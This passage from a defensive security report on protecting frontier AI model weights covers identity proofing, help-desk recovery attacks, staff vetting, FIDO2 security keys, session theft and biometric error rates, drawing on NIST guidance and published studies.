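| Stolen identity with genuine details | Checks of personal details against official records | Comparing the applicant's face with the issuer's photograph |
| Forged document with the worker's photograph | The comparison of face and document | Reading the chip, or comparing with the issuer's photograph |
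| Altered live video | A remote interview or face check | On-site proofing, or unpredictable requests during the call |
| Accomplice in the interview | A remote face check, if the accomplice resembles the photograph or uses their own identity | Comparing the person who does the work with the person interviewed |
| Hosted laptop | Checks of delivery address and network location | Collecting the laptop in person, or searching for remote-access software and devices |

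The hardest accomplice to catch is one who lends their own identity, as some did in the cases behind five guilty pleas announced by the Justice Department. That person could attend an on-site appointment, show a genuine passport, enrol a fingerprint and take the security key home for someone else to use. Even an IAL3 check would not expose the scheme, because the person is who they claim to be. The company could make this much harder by requiring everyone who handles weights to work on its premises, where colleagues would see who is doing the job.

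Accomplices are cheap to recruit. In one case, two of them earned at least $3,450 and $4,500, while the scheme brought in about $1.28 million in salaries, according to the Justice Department. Payments this small suggest that the risk of prison does not deter enough people to make accomplices scarce.

The latest indictment, announced in October 2026, concerns more than 70 companies and about $3 million in earnings. Help Net Security reported that it names two Americans and ten defendants based in China, and that the identities of two more remain sealed. In September, FBI agents searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and KVM devices. According to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026), the Justice Department did not say whether the arrests and the searches were connected. Adding the company counts from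 different cases would be misleading because some companies may appear more than once and the counts omit schemes that investigators have missed.

Most of these workers want salaries, but they can also use their access to steal data. According to the Justice Department, in early 2024 an overseas member of the New Jersey scheme took export-controlled technical data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. None of these cases involves a reported theft of frontier model weights, but a worker with access to weights could try to copy them in the same way.

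### Getting back in after losing a key

When an employee loses her security key and can't log in, the company has to decide whether the person asking for access is really her. If a help-desk agent makes that decision over the phone, the caller only has to convince the agent, who may be rushing through a queue of calls. Personal questions offer little protection because an attacker may find the answers in stolen data, and an insider may already know them.

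Attackers have tried to get into accounts by asking service desks to reset the login. In August 2023 Okta, which provides login systems, warned that callers had been trying to persuade service desks at several of its US customers to reset every authentication factor of highly privileged users. Clorox, which makes cleaning products, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that its contractor Cognizant had reset a password and multi-factor login for a caller in 2023 without checking who was calling. If so, the attacker didn't need to break any of the authentication technology. Clorox put the damage from the resulting attack at $380 million, and Cognizant denied responsibility.

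The simplest remedy is to enrol a spare key. NIST recommends encouraging people to register at least two authenticators so that they need recovery less often. Suppose a company has 200 staff and each key has a 5% chance of being lost in a given year. The company can expect ten recoveries a year if each person has one key, but only one every two years if each has two that are kept in different places and lost independently. However, a colleague could steal a spare left in a desk drawer.

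For the few remaining cases, the company can repeat the identity proofing in person. The employee brings her passport, and an agent compares her with the photograph and, ideally, with the biometric taken when she joined, which confirms that she is the person the company enrolled and not just someone with the same name. Requiring her to appear in person stops a remote caller, but an employee who is travelling may lose several days of work.

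A company can also require approval from the employee's manager and a second person. An attacker can imitate a manager's voice too, so each approver should log in with their own key to approve the request, rather than approve it by phone. They should then contact the employee through a number already on file. Their call or message could still reach a thief who has taken over her phone number. NIST recommends checking whether a number used in identity proofing has recently moved to a new user or device, and the same check makes sense before contacting the employee.

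A waiting period gives the real employee time to object if someone else has asked to restore her access. The company sends a notice to every address and device on file and waits, perhaps for a day, before the new key works. The delay helps only if she sees the notice, so an attacker may make the request on a weekend or while she is on a long flight. To make the wait less disruptive, the company can restore email first and access to the weights later, after the in-person check.

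The company can combine these methods, but it must not leave an easier route for urgent cases, because an attacker will claim that the case is urgent. It should also apply the rules to its own help desk, because an agent who can reset credentials alone can take over a colleague's account without deceiving anyone. Requiring a second person to approve each reset would prevent this unless the two collude.

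### Whether the right person can be trusted

Vetting assesses whether a correctly identified person is likely to misuse their access. It includes background checks, interviews and questions about finances or foreign contacts. Identity proofing has to come first, because a background check on a stolen identity will return the victim's record, which may well be clean. Vetting is still needed afterward, because even perfect proofing doesn't reveal debts, grievances or loyalty to another government.

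*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed public proposal for vetting staff who handle weights. It is a preliminary draft of requirements for RAND's highest security level, and the non-profit task force behind it consulted security staff from frontier AI companies. The draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for people with custody of the weights. Developers employed by outside suppliers also receive a level.

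Everyone, even at SenL-1, would complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure packet modelled on the form that the US government uses for background investigations. A company could check the answers only against sources that private organisations may lawfully use. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, investigators would also interview the employee and their references about the employee's character and reliability. Staff would report foreign contacts from SenL-3 upwards and travel from SenL-4 upwards, and those at SenL-5 would also face restrictions that continue after they leave.

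The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1, falling to every 13 months at SenL-5. It would also repeat the screening when someone moves to a more sensitive role or monitoring turns up a warning sign. Repetition matters because people change after they are hired. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for about three years when, according to prosecutors, he began uploading its files. Screening at hiring could not have detected conduct that had not yet begun, though it is unknown whether a later interview would have uncovered it.

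Thiergart and colleagues call private-sector vetting "inherently limited", and whether it is adequate is one of their main open questions. They suggest that companies may need government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new laws. A private employer can't search intelligence files, and a foreign service that places a candidate will try to give them a history that passes ordinary checks. Partly because vetting may be inadequate, the draft also requires two people to authorise critical operations on the weights.

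The law also limits private checks. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that California employers who commission certain background reports must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies should not share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject. The rules also help honest applicants challenge mistakes.

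A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists help with personnel vetting among the forms of assistance US agencies may offer AI companies. Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation on access. Government vetting might reveal foreign ties that a company would miss, but the company would have to act on the recommendation without being able to examine the basis for it.

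Just Security argues that companies should scale their scrutiny of staff to the harm each person's access could cause. Under this approach, most staff would need only basic checks, and the deepest checks would be reserved for the few who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. Just Security also argues for judging foreign staff by their contacts and conduct instead of excluding them by nationality. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, so exclusion would deprive companies of many of their best people, and it wouldn't stop a citizen who steals for money.

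## Security keys, smart cards and trusted devices

Once a company has enrolled the right person, it has to recognise her at every login. The most reliable way is to give her a device that holds a secret number and can prove that it does without revealing the number. The device may be a USB security key, a smart card, or a chip in her laptop or phone. Each is a possession factor, so a successful login shows that the device was used. A PIN or fingerprint adds some evidence about who used it.

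### How a security key logs someone in

Most security keys follow FIDO2, a set of specifications for logging in without sending a password. WebAuthn is the part that websites and browsers use. FIDO2 relies on public-key cryptography, in which a device generates a linked pair of numbers, a private key and a public key. The device signs messages with the private key. Anyone who has the public key can check these signatures but can't produce them.

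An engineer registers her key once:

1. The company's login server sends her browser a random number, called a challenge, and the server's domain name.
2. She touches the key, which generates a new pair of numbers for that domain alone.
3. The key returns the public key, and the server stores it with her account. The private key stays in the device.

At each login:

1. The server sends a fresh challenge.
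2. The browser checks that the domain in the request fits the page she is actually visiting, and passes the request to the key.
3. The key looks for a private key that it made for that domain. If it has one, it waits for her touch and then signs.
4. The server checks the signature against the stored public key. It also checks that the signed data contain its own address and the challenge it has just issued.

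In simplified form, the key computes

signature = Sign(private key, H(domain) ‖ flags ‖ counter ‖ H(challenge ‖ page address))

Here H is a hash function, which reduces any data to a short digest, and ‖ joins the items end to end. The flags record whether someone touched the key and whether it checked a PIN or fingerprint. Many keys also count their signatures, and a count that goes backwards suggests that someone has copied the key. The server stores only public keys, so a thief who steals its database cannot use it to log in.

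### What a fake site gets

Suppose the engineer follows a link to a copy of the login page whose address differs by one letter. The attacker's server relays everything between her and the real site. It can fetch a challenge from the real site and pass it to her browser, but her security key holds no private key for the fake domain, so it signs nothing. If the fake page requests a signature for the real domain, the browser blocks the request. A signature recorded at an earlier login also fails, because it covers an old challenge.

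This makes the method phishing-resistant. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of its authentication guidelines, also requires that the protection not depend on the user's vigilance. Even if the engineer believes the fake page is real, they have no usable credential to give it.

Other common methods are vulnerable to phishing. An attacker can collect a password through a fake page and use it until the user changes it. The page can also ask for the code that the real site has just texted to the user, and the attacker can enter it there before it expires. Codes from an authenticator app typically change every 30 to 60 seconds, which still leaves enough time to relay them. With push approvals, the attacker's login attempt sends a genuine prompt to the user's phone, and the user approves it, believing it is for their own login.

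Attackers also send prompts repeatedly until a tired employee approves one. NIST therefore no longer accepts prompts that need only a tap, and requires the user to copy a code between the phone and the login page. This makes an absent-minded approval less likely, but a fake login page can still relay the code.

Smart cards, such as the PIV cards used by US federal employees and the CAC cards used by military personnel, resist phishing by signing part of the exchange that sets up an encrypted connection. An attacker in the middle has one connection with the employee and another with the server, and a signature made for the first is not valid for the second. NIST considers this more secure than WebAuthn's check of the domain name because it works even if the attacker has fraudulently obtained a certificate for the real site's name. But the company has to run its own system for issuing certificates,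 and most laptops need a card reader.

### Touch, PIN and copies of the private key

Touching a security key establishes only user presence, meaning that someone is there. This stops malicious software from using the key silently, but a thief who has the key can touch it too. With user verification, the key also checks a PIN or fingerprint before it signs. The key does this check itself, so the PIN never reaches the website, and an attacker who collects the PIN through a fake page still needs the physical key. The server has to require the verification flag, or it may accept a touch alone even from a key that can check a PIN or fingerprint.

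People often call a FIDO2 credential a passkey. A device-bound passkey stays in the hardware that generated it. A synced passkey can be copied through a cloud account to the owner's other phones and laptops, so she can still log in if she loses one of them. But anyone who takes over the cloud account may also get the private key. Some services also let people share passkeys, and NIST lists sharing keys through an emailed link as a threat. An insider could then give an accomplice a working copy and keep her own, whereas lending a device-bound key leaves her without it.

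A company can block synced passkeys by requiring attestation at registration. The key sends a statement identifying its model, signed with a secret that the manufacturer installed, and the server rejects any model that is not on the company's list. NIST recommends attestation for systems used by federal staff and contractors. Attestation establishes what kind of device the employee registered, but not who will carry it.

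### NIST's three levels

NIST sorts login methods into three authentication assurance levels (AALs) in SP 800-63B-4, the volume of its guidelines that deals with authentication.

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence at login | One factor | Two factors | A cryptographic key plus a PIN, password or biometric |
| Phishing resistance | Optional | The organisation must offer it | Required |
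| Private key that can leave the device | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Longest session | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (required) |
| Logout after inactivity | Optional | 1 hour (recommended) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

A security key with a PIN, a smart card with a PIN, or a suitable chip inside a laptop can meet AAL3, but a synced passkey can't. AAL3 also requires a deliberate action, such as a touch, at every login. After a period of inactivity, a user can resume an AAL2 session with only a password or biometric, but at AAL3 she has to repeat the full login.

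AAL3 is a reasonable minimum for anyone who can copy or alter weights, since the equipment is cheap and the group is small. It gives "very high confidence" that the person logging in controls the enrolled device. Authenticator assurance levels are separate from the identity assurance levels used at hiring, so a company can meet AAL3 without having carefully verified an employee's identity.

### Evidence from Google

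The most detailed field study is *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), from Google and New York University. The researchers matched lists of hijacked accounts with Google's login records from February to May 2018. When Google considered a login suspicious, it asked for further proof, and the researchers counted how often the hijackers could supply it. They examined 50,867 of these requests to phishers and 453 to attackers who had targeted a particular victim.

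| Proof requested | Phishing attempts blocked | Targeted attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Code from an app | 94% ± 7 | Too few to report |
| Code by text message | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Prompt on a phone | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Security key | 100% ± 28 | 2 out of 2 |

Good evidence shows that phone prompts work better than texted codes. Doerfler and colleagues think this is partly because prompts show the location and type of device behind a login, which can alert the victim.

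The 100% result for security keys is very uncertain, because a margin of error of 28 percentage points corresponds to only about 12 attempts under the usual formula. If those attempts were independent and none succeeded, the attackers' true success rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The study also counted an attempt as blocked if the attacker skipped the key and tried another method, which happened in a quarter of these cases. Google asked for the strongest proof that each account supported, so people with keys may have differed from people with texted codes in other ways. The way the signature works is a stronger reason to expect keys to stop phishing than Google's small sample, though the sample is consistent with it.

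*New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), Google's own summary of the research, reports that no user who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation. Some of the attackers belonged to hack-for-hire groups, which charged about $750 to break into an account. Google estimated that only one user in a million faced this level of risk, but someone with access to frontier weights is an obvious target.

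Google had already given keys to its staff. *Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, described a two-year deployment that began inside the company and covered 50,000 employees, according to SecureIDNews' *Google releases study on security keys*. CyberScoop reported that logging in with a key took nearly two-thirds less time than with a texted code. The rate of failed logins despite correct use was zero for keys and 3% for one-time codes.

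Google, which had more than 85,000 employees by July 2018, told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it had seen no reported or confirmed takeovers of their work accounts since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. This is Google's own statement about attacks it knew of, and it did not include a takeover rate for earlier years. It is still useful evidence because it covers the whole workforce of a large technology company. Those early keys used U2F, an older interface that WebAuthn was designed to replace, according to ImperialViolet's *Security Keys* (2018).

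In April 2026 OpenAI introduced an optional setting for ChatGPT accounts that requires a passkey or security key and turns off passwords (*Introducing Advanced Account Security*, 2026). It made the setting compulsory from June for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security researchers more permissive models. OpenAI originally accepted software-based passkeys from these members. From 1 September they also needed a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's announcement gives no account takeover rates, and these rules apply to users, not to the staff who handle its weights.

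### Which rates matter

A random guess at a security key's signature would succeed too rarely for any test to measure, so security keys have no error rate like a fingerprint reader's. Researchers can instead measure how people use and lose their keys.

A lost key poses a greater risk the longer it goes unreported. NIST tells organisations to treat a lost authenticator as stolen or compromised and to disable it promptly. If 200 staff lose ten keys a year and take an average of two days to report each loss, lost keys remain usable for a total of 20 days a year. If staff report each loss within two hours, the total falls to less than one day. An employee who fears punishment for losing a key will probably report it late.

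Key lending is harder to count. A login with a borrowed key looks like the owner's, so the company learns of lending only from other evidence, such as camera footage or a colleague's report. Lending could therefore be common even if few cases are known.

Lockouts and fallback logins can be frequent. Among Google users with two-factor login, Doerfler and colleagues found that only 67% of security key requests succeeded, compared with 82% for texted codes. When they excluded people who gave up or chose another method, the figure for keys rose to about 100%, so the keys worked when people used them. Phones have a similar problem. Thomas and Moscicki reported that in another Google experiment, 38% of users did not have access to their phones when asked for them.

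A company should therefore record what share of logins use something other than the key.

### How attackers get round a key

An insider can lend a security key as easily as a badge, and Linwei Ding allegedly lent his badge to an intern. A PIN makes lending a key only slightly harder, because the insider can share the PIN too. Many fingerprint keys let anyone who knows the PIN enrol another finger, so the insider could add an accomplice's. A company can prevent this by controlling enrolment or by using a separate fingerprint reader that it manages. A key also works normally when someone forces the insider to log in. NIST concedes that authentication can do "virtually nothing" to stop users who collude with an attacker.

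A thief needs both the key and the PIN. A colleague who has seen an employee type her PIN can take the key from her desk at lunch and put it back before she returns. Some keys are small enough to stay in a laptop permanently, so someone who steals the laptop also gets the key. Even taking the key briefly may be enough if the thief uses it to register a key of his own. NIST requires the organisation to notify the user when someone adds a new authenticator, through a channel separate from the one used to add it. For accounts that can reach weights, the company could also have a second person approve the addition.

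A remote attacker may not need the key if the site accepts a weaker method. He can build a fake page that reports a problem with the key and offers to accept a texted code instead. In *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?*, Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues tested this attack with a copy of Google's login page. They found that 55% of the participants who used FIDO fell for it, and considered 35% potentially susceptible. Training may help a little, but the company can prevent the attack by refusing weaker methods for sensitive accounts. It then needs spare keys and in-person recovery, because a remote reset would give attackers another way to get in without the key.

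Malware on the workstation is harder to defend against. WebAuthn relies on the browser to report correctly which page the user is visiting. Malware that controls the browser can wait until the engineer expects to tap her key, then substitute a request to log in to the weight store. Most keys have no screen, so she can't see what she is approving. Requiring a touch limits the attacker to moments when she is willing to tap, but if she taps many times a day, he has many chances.

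An attacker may also be able to copy a key. In September 2024 the security firm NinjaLab disclosed a flaw in some older YubiKeys, a popular brand made by Yubico, and in other products that use the same chip maker's code. The flaw allowed a side-channel attack, which infers a secret from physical traces of a computation, in this case electromagnetic emissions. An attacker would need physical possession of the key, specialist equipment and considerable skill, and might also need the owner's password or PIN.

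Yubico rated the flaw as moderate. It had already replaced the affected code in newly made keys, but owners can't update the older ones. For most people the risk is small, since a thief who has the key can use it without copying it. The flaw deserves more attention for staff with access to weights, because an insider could in principle borrow a colleague's key, copy it and return it, leaving the owner with no missing key to report. Replacing the older keys is cheap, since two new keys for each of 200 people would cost $8,000 at $20 each, the price KrebsOnSecurity gave for a basic key in 2018.

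The last way to bypass a security key is to steal the session after a legitimate login. So that the engineer doesn't have to tap her key for every request, the server gives her browser a session token, usually in a small file called a cookie, and accepts any request that carries it. Malware can copy the token to another machine, where the attacker can use it without the key until it expires.

The command-line tools that engineers use to move large files often store similar tokens. NIST warns that these tokens can remain valid long after the user has left, and tells services not to treat one as evidence that she is present. An insider can also copy her own token to a home computer or send it to an accomplice, and its use would still appear in the log under her account.

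### Securing the laptop and the session

A company can accept logins only from computers it manages. It installs a certificate on each laptop and keeps the matching private key in the laptop's security chip. The laptop must prove that it holds this key before the server accepts a connection, so a password, token or security key does not work on an unmanaged computer. The server can also check whether the laptop has current security updates and an encrypted disk.

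Device trust of this kind stops a remote thief and makes it harder for an insider to work from home on an unmonitored computer. It does not stop malware on the managed laptop itself or expose a laptop farm, where the host has the machine the company shipped.

A company can also bind the session token to the laptop. With device-bound session credentials, the browser generates a pair of keys when the user logs in and can keep the private key in the laptop's security chip. The server issues cookies that expire within minutes and renews them only if the browser signs a new challenge, so a copied cookie soon stops working on other machines. NIST describes the specification as emerging and allows organisations to extend session limits when they use such protections. Malware can still send requests from the laptop itself, but only while it stays there, where the company's security software may detect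 it.

Sessions that use ordinary tokens should be shorter. If an attacker steals a token at a random moment in a 12-hour session, it will work for another six hours on average, compared with 15 days for a 30-day session. Even in six hours, the attacker could copy 2.7 terabytes at one gigabit per second, which may be enough for a large model's weights. The 15-minute inactivity limit wouldn't stop this, because the attacker's requests count as activity.

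Shortening sessions much further would mean more frequent logins, and NIST warns that constant requests for credentials encourage workarounds, such as storing a PIN so that software can enter it automatically. Limiting how much data a session can transfer would address the copying more directly.

It is usually better to ask for a fresh login before sensitive actions. An engineer might work all morning on one login but have to enter her PIN and touch her key again before she exports a checkpoint, changes training code or adds a new key to her account. A Google spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity that how often the company asked staff for their keys depended on the sensitivity of the application and the user's risk at the time. An attacker with only a stolen session token could not complete the new login. Malware could still wait for the engineer to touch her key, so a company might allow sensitive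 actions only from separate workstations without email or general web access.

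## Fingerprint, iris, face and vein recognition

An employee can't lend a colleague her iris as she could her security key and PIN. A company that wants better evidence of who is at the door or keyboard may therefore add a strong biometric, a bodily trait distinctive enough to verify one person with very few errors. Vendors sell systems that use fingerprints, irises, faces or the veins of the hand. There is extensive public testing of the first three but little of vein recognition.

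### From a scan to a decision

Like the fingerprint reader described earlier, all of these systems compare features from a new scan with a stored reference, called a template, and accept the person if the two are similar enough to meet a set threshold. Before extracting features, the software checks the image's quality and prompts for another scan if the image is blurred or partly hidden.

The quality check has a large effect on error rates. In IREX 10, its ongoing test of iris software, NIST found that discarding the lowest-quality 1% of searches removed almost 20% of the misses. Most misses occur when someone blinks, moves or looks away as the camera takes the picture. A vendor can therefore improve its published accuracy by rejecting more images, but staff then have to repeat the scan more often to get through the door.

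### What the software compares

Most fingerprint software looks for minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. The template lists the position and direction of each point, and a full print usually has several dozen. To compare two prints, the software shifts and rotates one set of points over the other and counts how many coincide within a small tolerance. A phone's sensor covers only part of the fingertip and captures fewer points, so the owner usually has to touch it several times at enrolment.

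Face recognition software passes each photograph through a neural network that converts it into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people until pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people don't. A common way to compare two embeddings, x and y, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (x · y) ÷ (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

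A value near 1 means the two lists point in almost the same direction. The individual numbers don't correspond to features such as the width of the nose, so testers have to measure how often two strangers will match rather than work it out from anatomy.

Vein readers shine near-infrared light on a finger or palm. Haemoglobin in the blood absorbs the light, so the veins show up as dark lines. The software traces the lines, aligns them with those in the template and measures how much they overlap.

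### Why unrelated irises so rarely match

John Daugman of the University of Cambridge developed the best-known iris recognition method. Unusually, anyone can estimate its false match rate with school statistics. The software finds the coloured ring around the pupil and unrolls it into a rectangle, which removes the effect of changes in pupil size. It then applies small wave-shaped filters at many points and records two bits at each, depending on how the light and dark texture lines up with the wave, to produce a 2,048-bit code. A separate mask marks the bits spoiled by eyelids, eyelashes or reflections.

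The score is the Hamming distance (HD), the share of usable bits that differ:

HD = (usable bits that differ) ÷ (bits usable in both codes)

Identical codes have a distance of 0. In codes from unrelated eyes, each pair of bits is about as likely to differ as to agree, so the distance is close to 0.5. Codes from two images of the same eye had an average distance of 0.11 in one of Daugman's tests.

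If all 2,048 bits were independent, the distances between unrelated eyes would hardly vary at all. But one furrow in the iris affects many neighbouring bits. Daugman compared 9.1 million pairs of different eyes and found a standard deviation of 0.0317. The share of heads in N tosses of a fair coin has a standard deviation of √(0.25/N), so

N = 0.25 ÷ 0.0317² ≈ 249

Comparing two unrelated irises is therefore roughly like tossing 249 coins. With a threshold of 0.32, a false match requires at most 79 of the 249 to come up "different". The chance of this is

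P(HD ≤ 0.32) = Σ C(249, k) ÷ 2²⁴⁹, summed over k from 0 to 79, ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹

or about 1 in 250 million. People also tilt their heads, so the software tries one code in several positions against the other and keeps the best result. Seven positions give an impostor up to seven chances, which raises the probability to about 1 in 35 million.

The chance of a false match rises steeply as the threshold becomes more lenient. At a threshold of 0.40, it is about 1 in 1,350 for each position. The chance also rises when less of the iris is visible. If eyelids hide half the code and leave the equivalent of 125 coins, it is about 1 in 28,000 at a threshold of 0.32. Iris software should therefore require closer agreement when fewer bits are usable.

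The calculation extrapolates far into the tail of a curve, but large tests give results of a similar size. *IREX IX Part One* (Quinn, Grother and Matey, 2018) tested 46 algorithms from 13 developers on about 700,000 iris images collected in the field. Searching records of 160,000 people, the best one-to-many algorithm returned a false match in 1 of every 1,000 searches for unenrolled people, while missing 0.67% of enrolled people. If the comparisons were independent, that is about one false match per 160 million comparisons.

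Some iris software doesn't use Daugman's codes, and the coin calculation doesn't apply to it. According to NIST, Daugman has reported that a person's two eyes, and the eyes of twins, resemble each other very slightly in his method but much more in some newer deep-learning methods. A buyer should therefore ask which method a product uses.

### Measured error rates

NIST continually tests submitted software on images that the developers never see. Its face test, FRTE, covers more than 350 algorithms. The face figure in the table below comes from Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. It is for an algorithm that ranked 112th on photographs taken at borders, so more than a hundred others did better.

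NIST's MINEX tests cover one-to-one fingerprint comparison using standard templates that different makers' products can exchange (Fiumara, 2025, *Friction Ridge Technology Evaluations at NIST*). The table gives the range for the four products at the top of NIST's *MINEX III Compliant Submissions*.

NIST has no comparable ongoing test for veins, so buyers depend on vendors' claims and small academic studies. In one study, researchers at the University of Twente collected 1,440 finger vein images from 60 volunteers and reported an equal error rate of 0.4%.

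| Trait and test | Date | Data | False non-match rate | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, NIST FRTE, 112th algorithm | March 2026 | Border photographs | 1.08% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Iris, NIST IREX IX, best algorithm | April 2018 | Field images, both eyes | 0.57% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Iris, NIST IREX 10, one algorithm below the leaders | May 2026 | Both eyes, 500,000 people enrolled | 0.51% of searches | 1 in 100 searches |
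| Fingerprint, NIST MINEX III, four products | November 2025 to October 2026 | Stored prints, one finger | 0.27% to 0.49% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Finger vein, University of Twente | 2013 | 60 volunteers | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The face algorithm had to meet a false match limit a hundred times stricter than the fingerprint test's, which could partly explain the apparent advantage of fingerprints here. The vein study allowed 40 times as many false matches as the fingerprint test. The IREX 10 limit, which looks the most lenient, is 1 false match in 100 searches of 500,000 people each. If comparisons were independent, that would be about 1 false match in 50 million comparisons.

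Results at one threshold don't reliably predict results at another. With both eyes, the IREX 10 algorithm missed 0.51% of people when NIST allowed a false positive in 1 search in 100, and 0.61% when it allowed 1 in 1,000. With one eye, the same change raised misses from 1.2% to 11.3%. A buyer who saw only the results at the looser threshold would badly underestimate the benefit of scanning both eyes.

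Even within a single trait, products rank differently depending on the task. NIST's fingerprint list ranks products by their results with two fingers at a false match rate of 1 in 100, and Bio Web Solutions comes first. With one finger and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, however, its false non-match rate is 0.49%, compared with 0.27% for a product from Neurotechnology, a Lithuanian company. A face algorithm from the American company ROC came fourth on police mugshots but 14th when one photograph showed the head turned by 45 degrees or more.

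Image quality also depends on the conditions of capture. A border officer can tell a traveller to stand still and take off a hat, whereas a phone owner has a small sensor and no help, and may be in the rain. Laboratories that certify phones and keys for the FIDO Alliance test the whole device with volunteers. This reveals failures at the sensor that tests on stored images miss, but the laboratories test far fewer people than NIST's image collections contain. Quinn and colleagues advise caution in applying their numbers to other cameras and conditions.

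Marketing figures can be even harder to use. Neurotechnology's *IREX 10 Evaluation* advertises 99.83% accuracy with two eyes, which is how often the correct person ranked first in the list of candidates. That measure suits a detective who will examine the list, but it doesn't show whether a door would stay shut for a stranger, because someone ranks first even when the person scanned isn't enrolled.

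Low error rates are also hard to measure. ROC argued in slides for a NIST conference that the best face algorithms now need tests at false match rates of 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100 million, and conceded that these tests would require a lot of data. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of 1 in 100 million would require 300 million independent comparisons without a false match.

### Fingers, light, masks and age

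Worn or dry skin breaks up the ridges of a fingerprint, and the software may read the breaks as ridge endings. Water fills the valleys between ridges and makes neighbouring ridges merge. A fingerprint scanner can prompt the employee to dry her finger and try again. The FIDO Alliance allows such retries within a single transaction, which should last no more than 30 seconds. A certified false rejection rate can therefore leave out some delays at the door, because a failed attempt followed by a successful retry doesn't count as a rejection. Enrolling a finger on each hand gives the employee an alternative when one is cut or covered by a plaster.

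Scanning both irises helps less than one might expect because a blink or movement usually spoils both images. The IREX 10 algorithm failed to recognize 1.2% of people when using one eye. If the two eyes failed independently, it would fail for only 0.014% when using both, but the measured rate was 0.51%, about 35 times higher. Asking an employee to look again a second later probably helps more than scanning the second eye, at least for honest users.

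Iris cameras supply their own near-infrared light. According to NIST, melanin, the pigment that makes eyes dark, is nearly transparent at these wavelengths, so the camera can capture texture in dark brown eyes that an ordinary photograph would miss. Face recognition depends more on the lighting in the room. Some products use an ordinary camera by day and an infrared one at night, and a laboratory testing them may have to change its tests to cover both.

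Masks hide many of the facial features that recognition algorithms use. In July 2020 NIST digitally added masks to photographs and tested algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. The best failed to match about 5% of masked faces, compared with 0.3% of unmasked ones, and many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50% of masked faces. Newer software matches masked faces more accurately, but a company whose staff wear masks in a clean area should test its system on masked faces.

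Faces change visibly with age, and NIST's face test includes a separate category for photographs taken at least 12 years apart. The evidence on irises conflicts. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame reported in 2012 that false non-matches rose by about 150% over three years, but a NIST study the following year found no widespread ageing effect over periods of up to nine years. Even a 150% rise would only take a false non-match rate of 0.5% to about 1.25%. A company can avoid most of the problem by taking new scans when it repeats an employee's vetting. NIST also allows systems to update a template gradually from later scans if they then delete the scans.

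Face recognition has particular difficulty distinguishing identical twins, and NIST (2022) tested it separately on identical and fraternal twins. For irises, NIST uses 5,078 images from 691 twins, which yield 72,587 comparisons involving twins. An employee's identical twin is unlikely to try to steal a model, but a fingerprint or iris reader would protect against this better than face recognition.

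### Differences between groups of people

The average false match rate of a face recognition algorithm can be misleading because the rate can vary widely between demographic groups. In *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, then compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth and lists the best and worst results. NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

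If one group's false match rate were 100 times the overall rate of 3 in 100,000, an impostor from that group would have a 0.3% chance of matching another member on one try, which is 30 times NIST's limit for authentication. NIST requires a single fixed threshold for everyone, so the company has to choose one strict enough for the group with the most false matches. The stricter threshold makes false rejections more common for all staff.

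Iris results vary less. Quinn and colleagues found that sex affected some algorithms, but not always in the same direction. The largest difference was in one developer's algorithms, which had twice the false non-match rate for women as for men. Most algorithms did best on white people and worst on Asian people. Where race had a noticeable effect, white people were less likely to be falsely rejected but more likely to be falsely matched with each other. The images came from many places over several years, so differences in cameras or lighting may explain some of these results.

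NIST's May 2026 report on an iris algorithm found that race, sex and eye colour together explained almost none of the variation in misses across 311,452 searches. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because misses are so rare that these traits would predict individual misses poorly even if one group were missed twice as often as another. The results for Black women are also less certain, because they made up only 1.9% of the test data, compared with 68.5% for white men.

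### Staff who cannot enrol

Some people have no usable fingerprints because of an injury, a skin condition or years of manual work. Eye disease or surgery can affect an iris scan. The failure-to-enrol rate measures how often enrolment fails, but testers can calculate it per person or per transaction. If 196 of 200 staff enrol at once and the other four fail three times each, 2% of the staff can't enrol, but 12 of the 208 enrolment transactions, or 5.8%, failed. The FIDO Alliance warns about this difference.

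Tests on stored images provide little evidence of how often people fail to enrol. The IREX 10 algorithm had a failure-to-enrol rate of zero, but it processed images that an operator had already captured. Someone who couldn't open their eyes wide enough for the camera might not appear in the data.

For these employees, the company could enrol a different finger or offer an iris reader. NIST requires a non-biometric option for everyone. At a door, this might be a smart card and PIN, with a guard who compares the employee with the photograph on file. On a workstation, it might be a security key and PIN, with a second person's approval before the employee exports weights. If the company limits each alternative to the people who need it, a thief with a stolen badge can't get the easier check just by asking for it.

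### The limits that NIST and FIDO set

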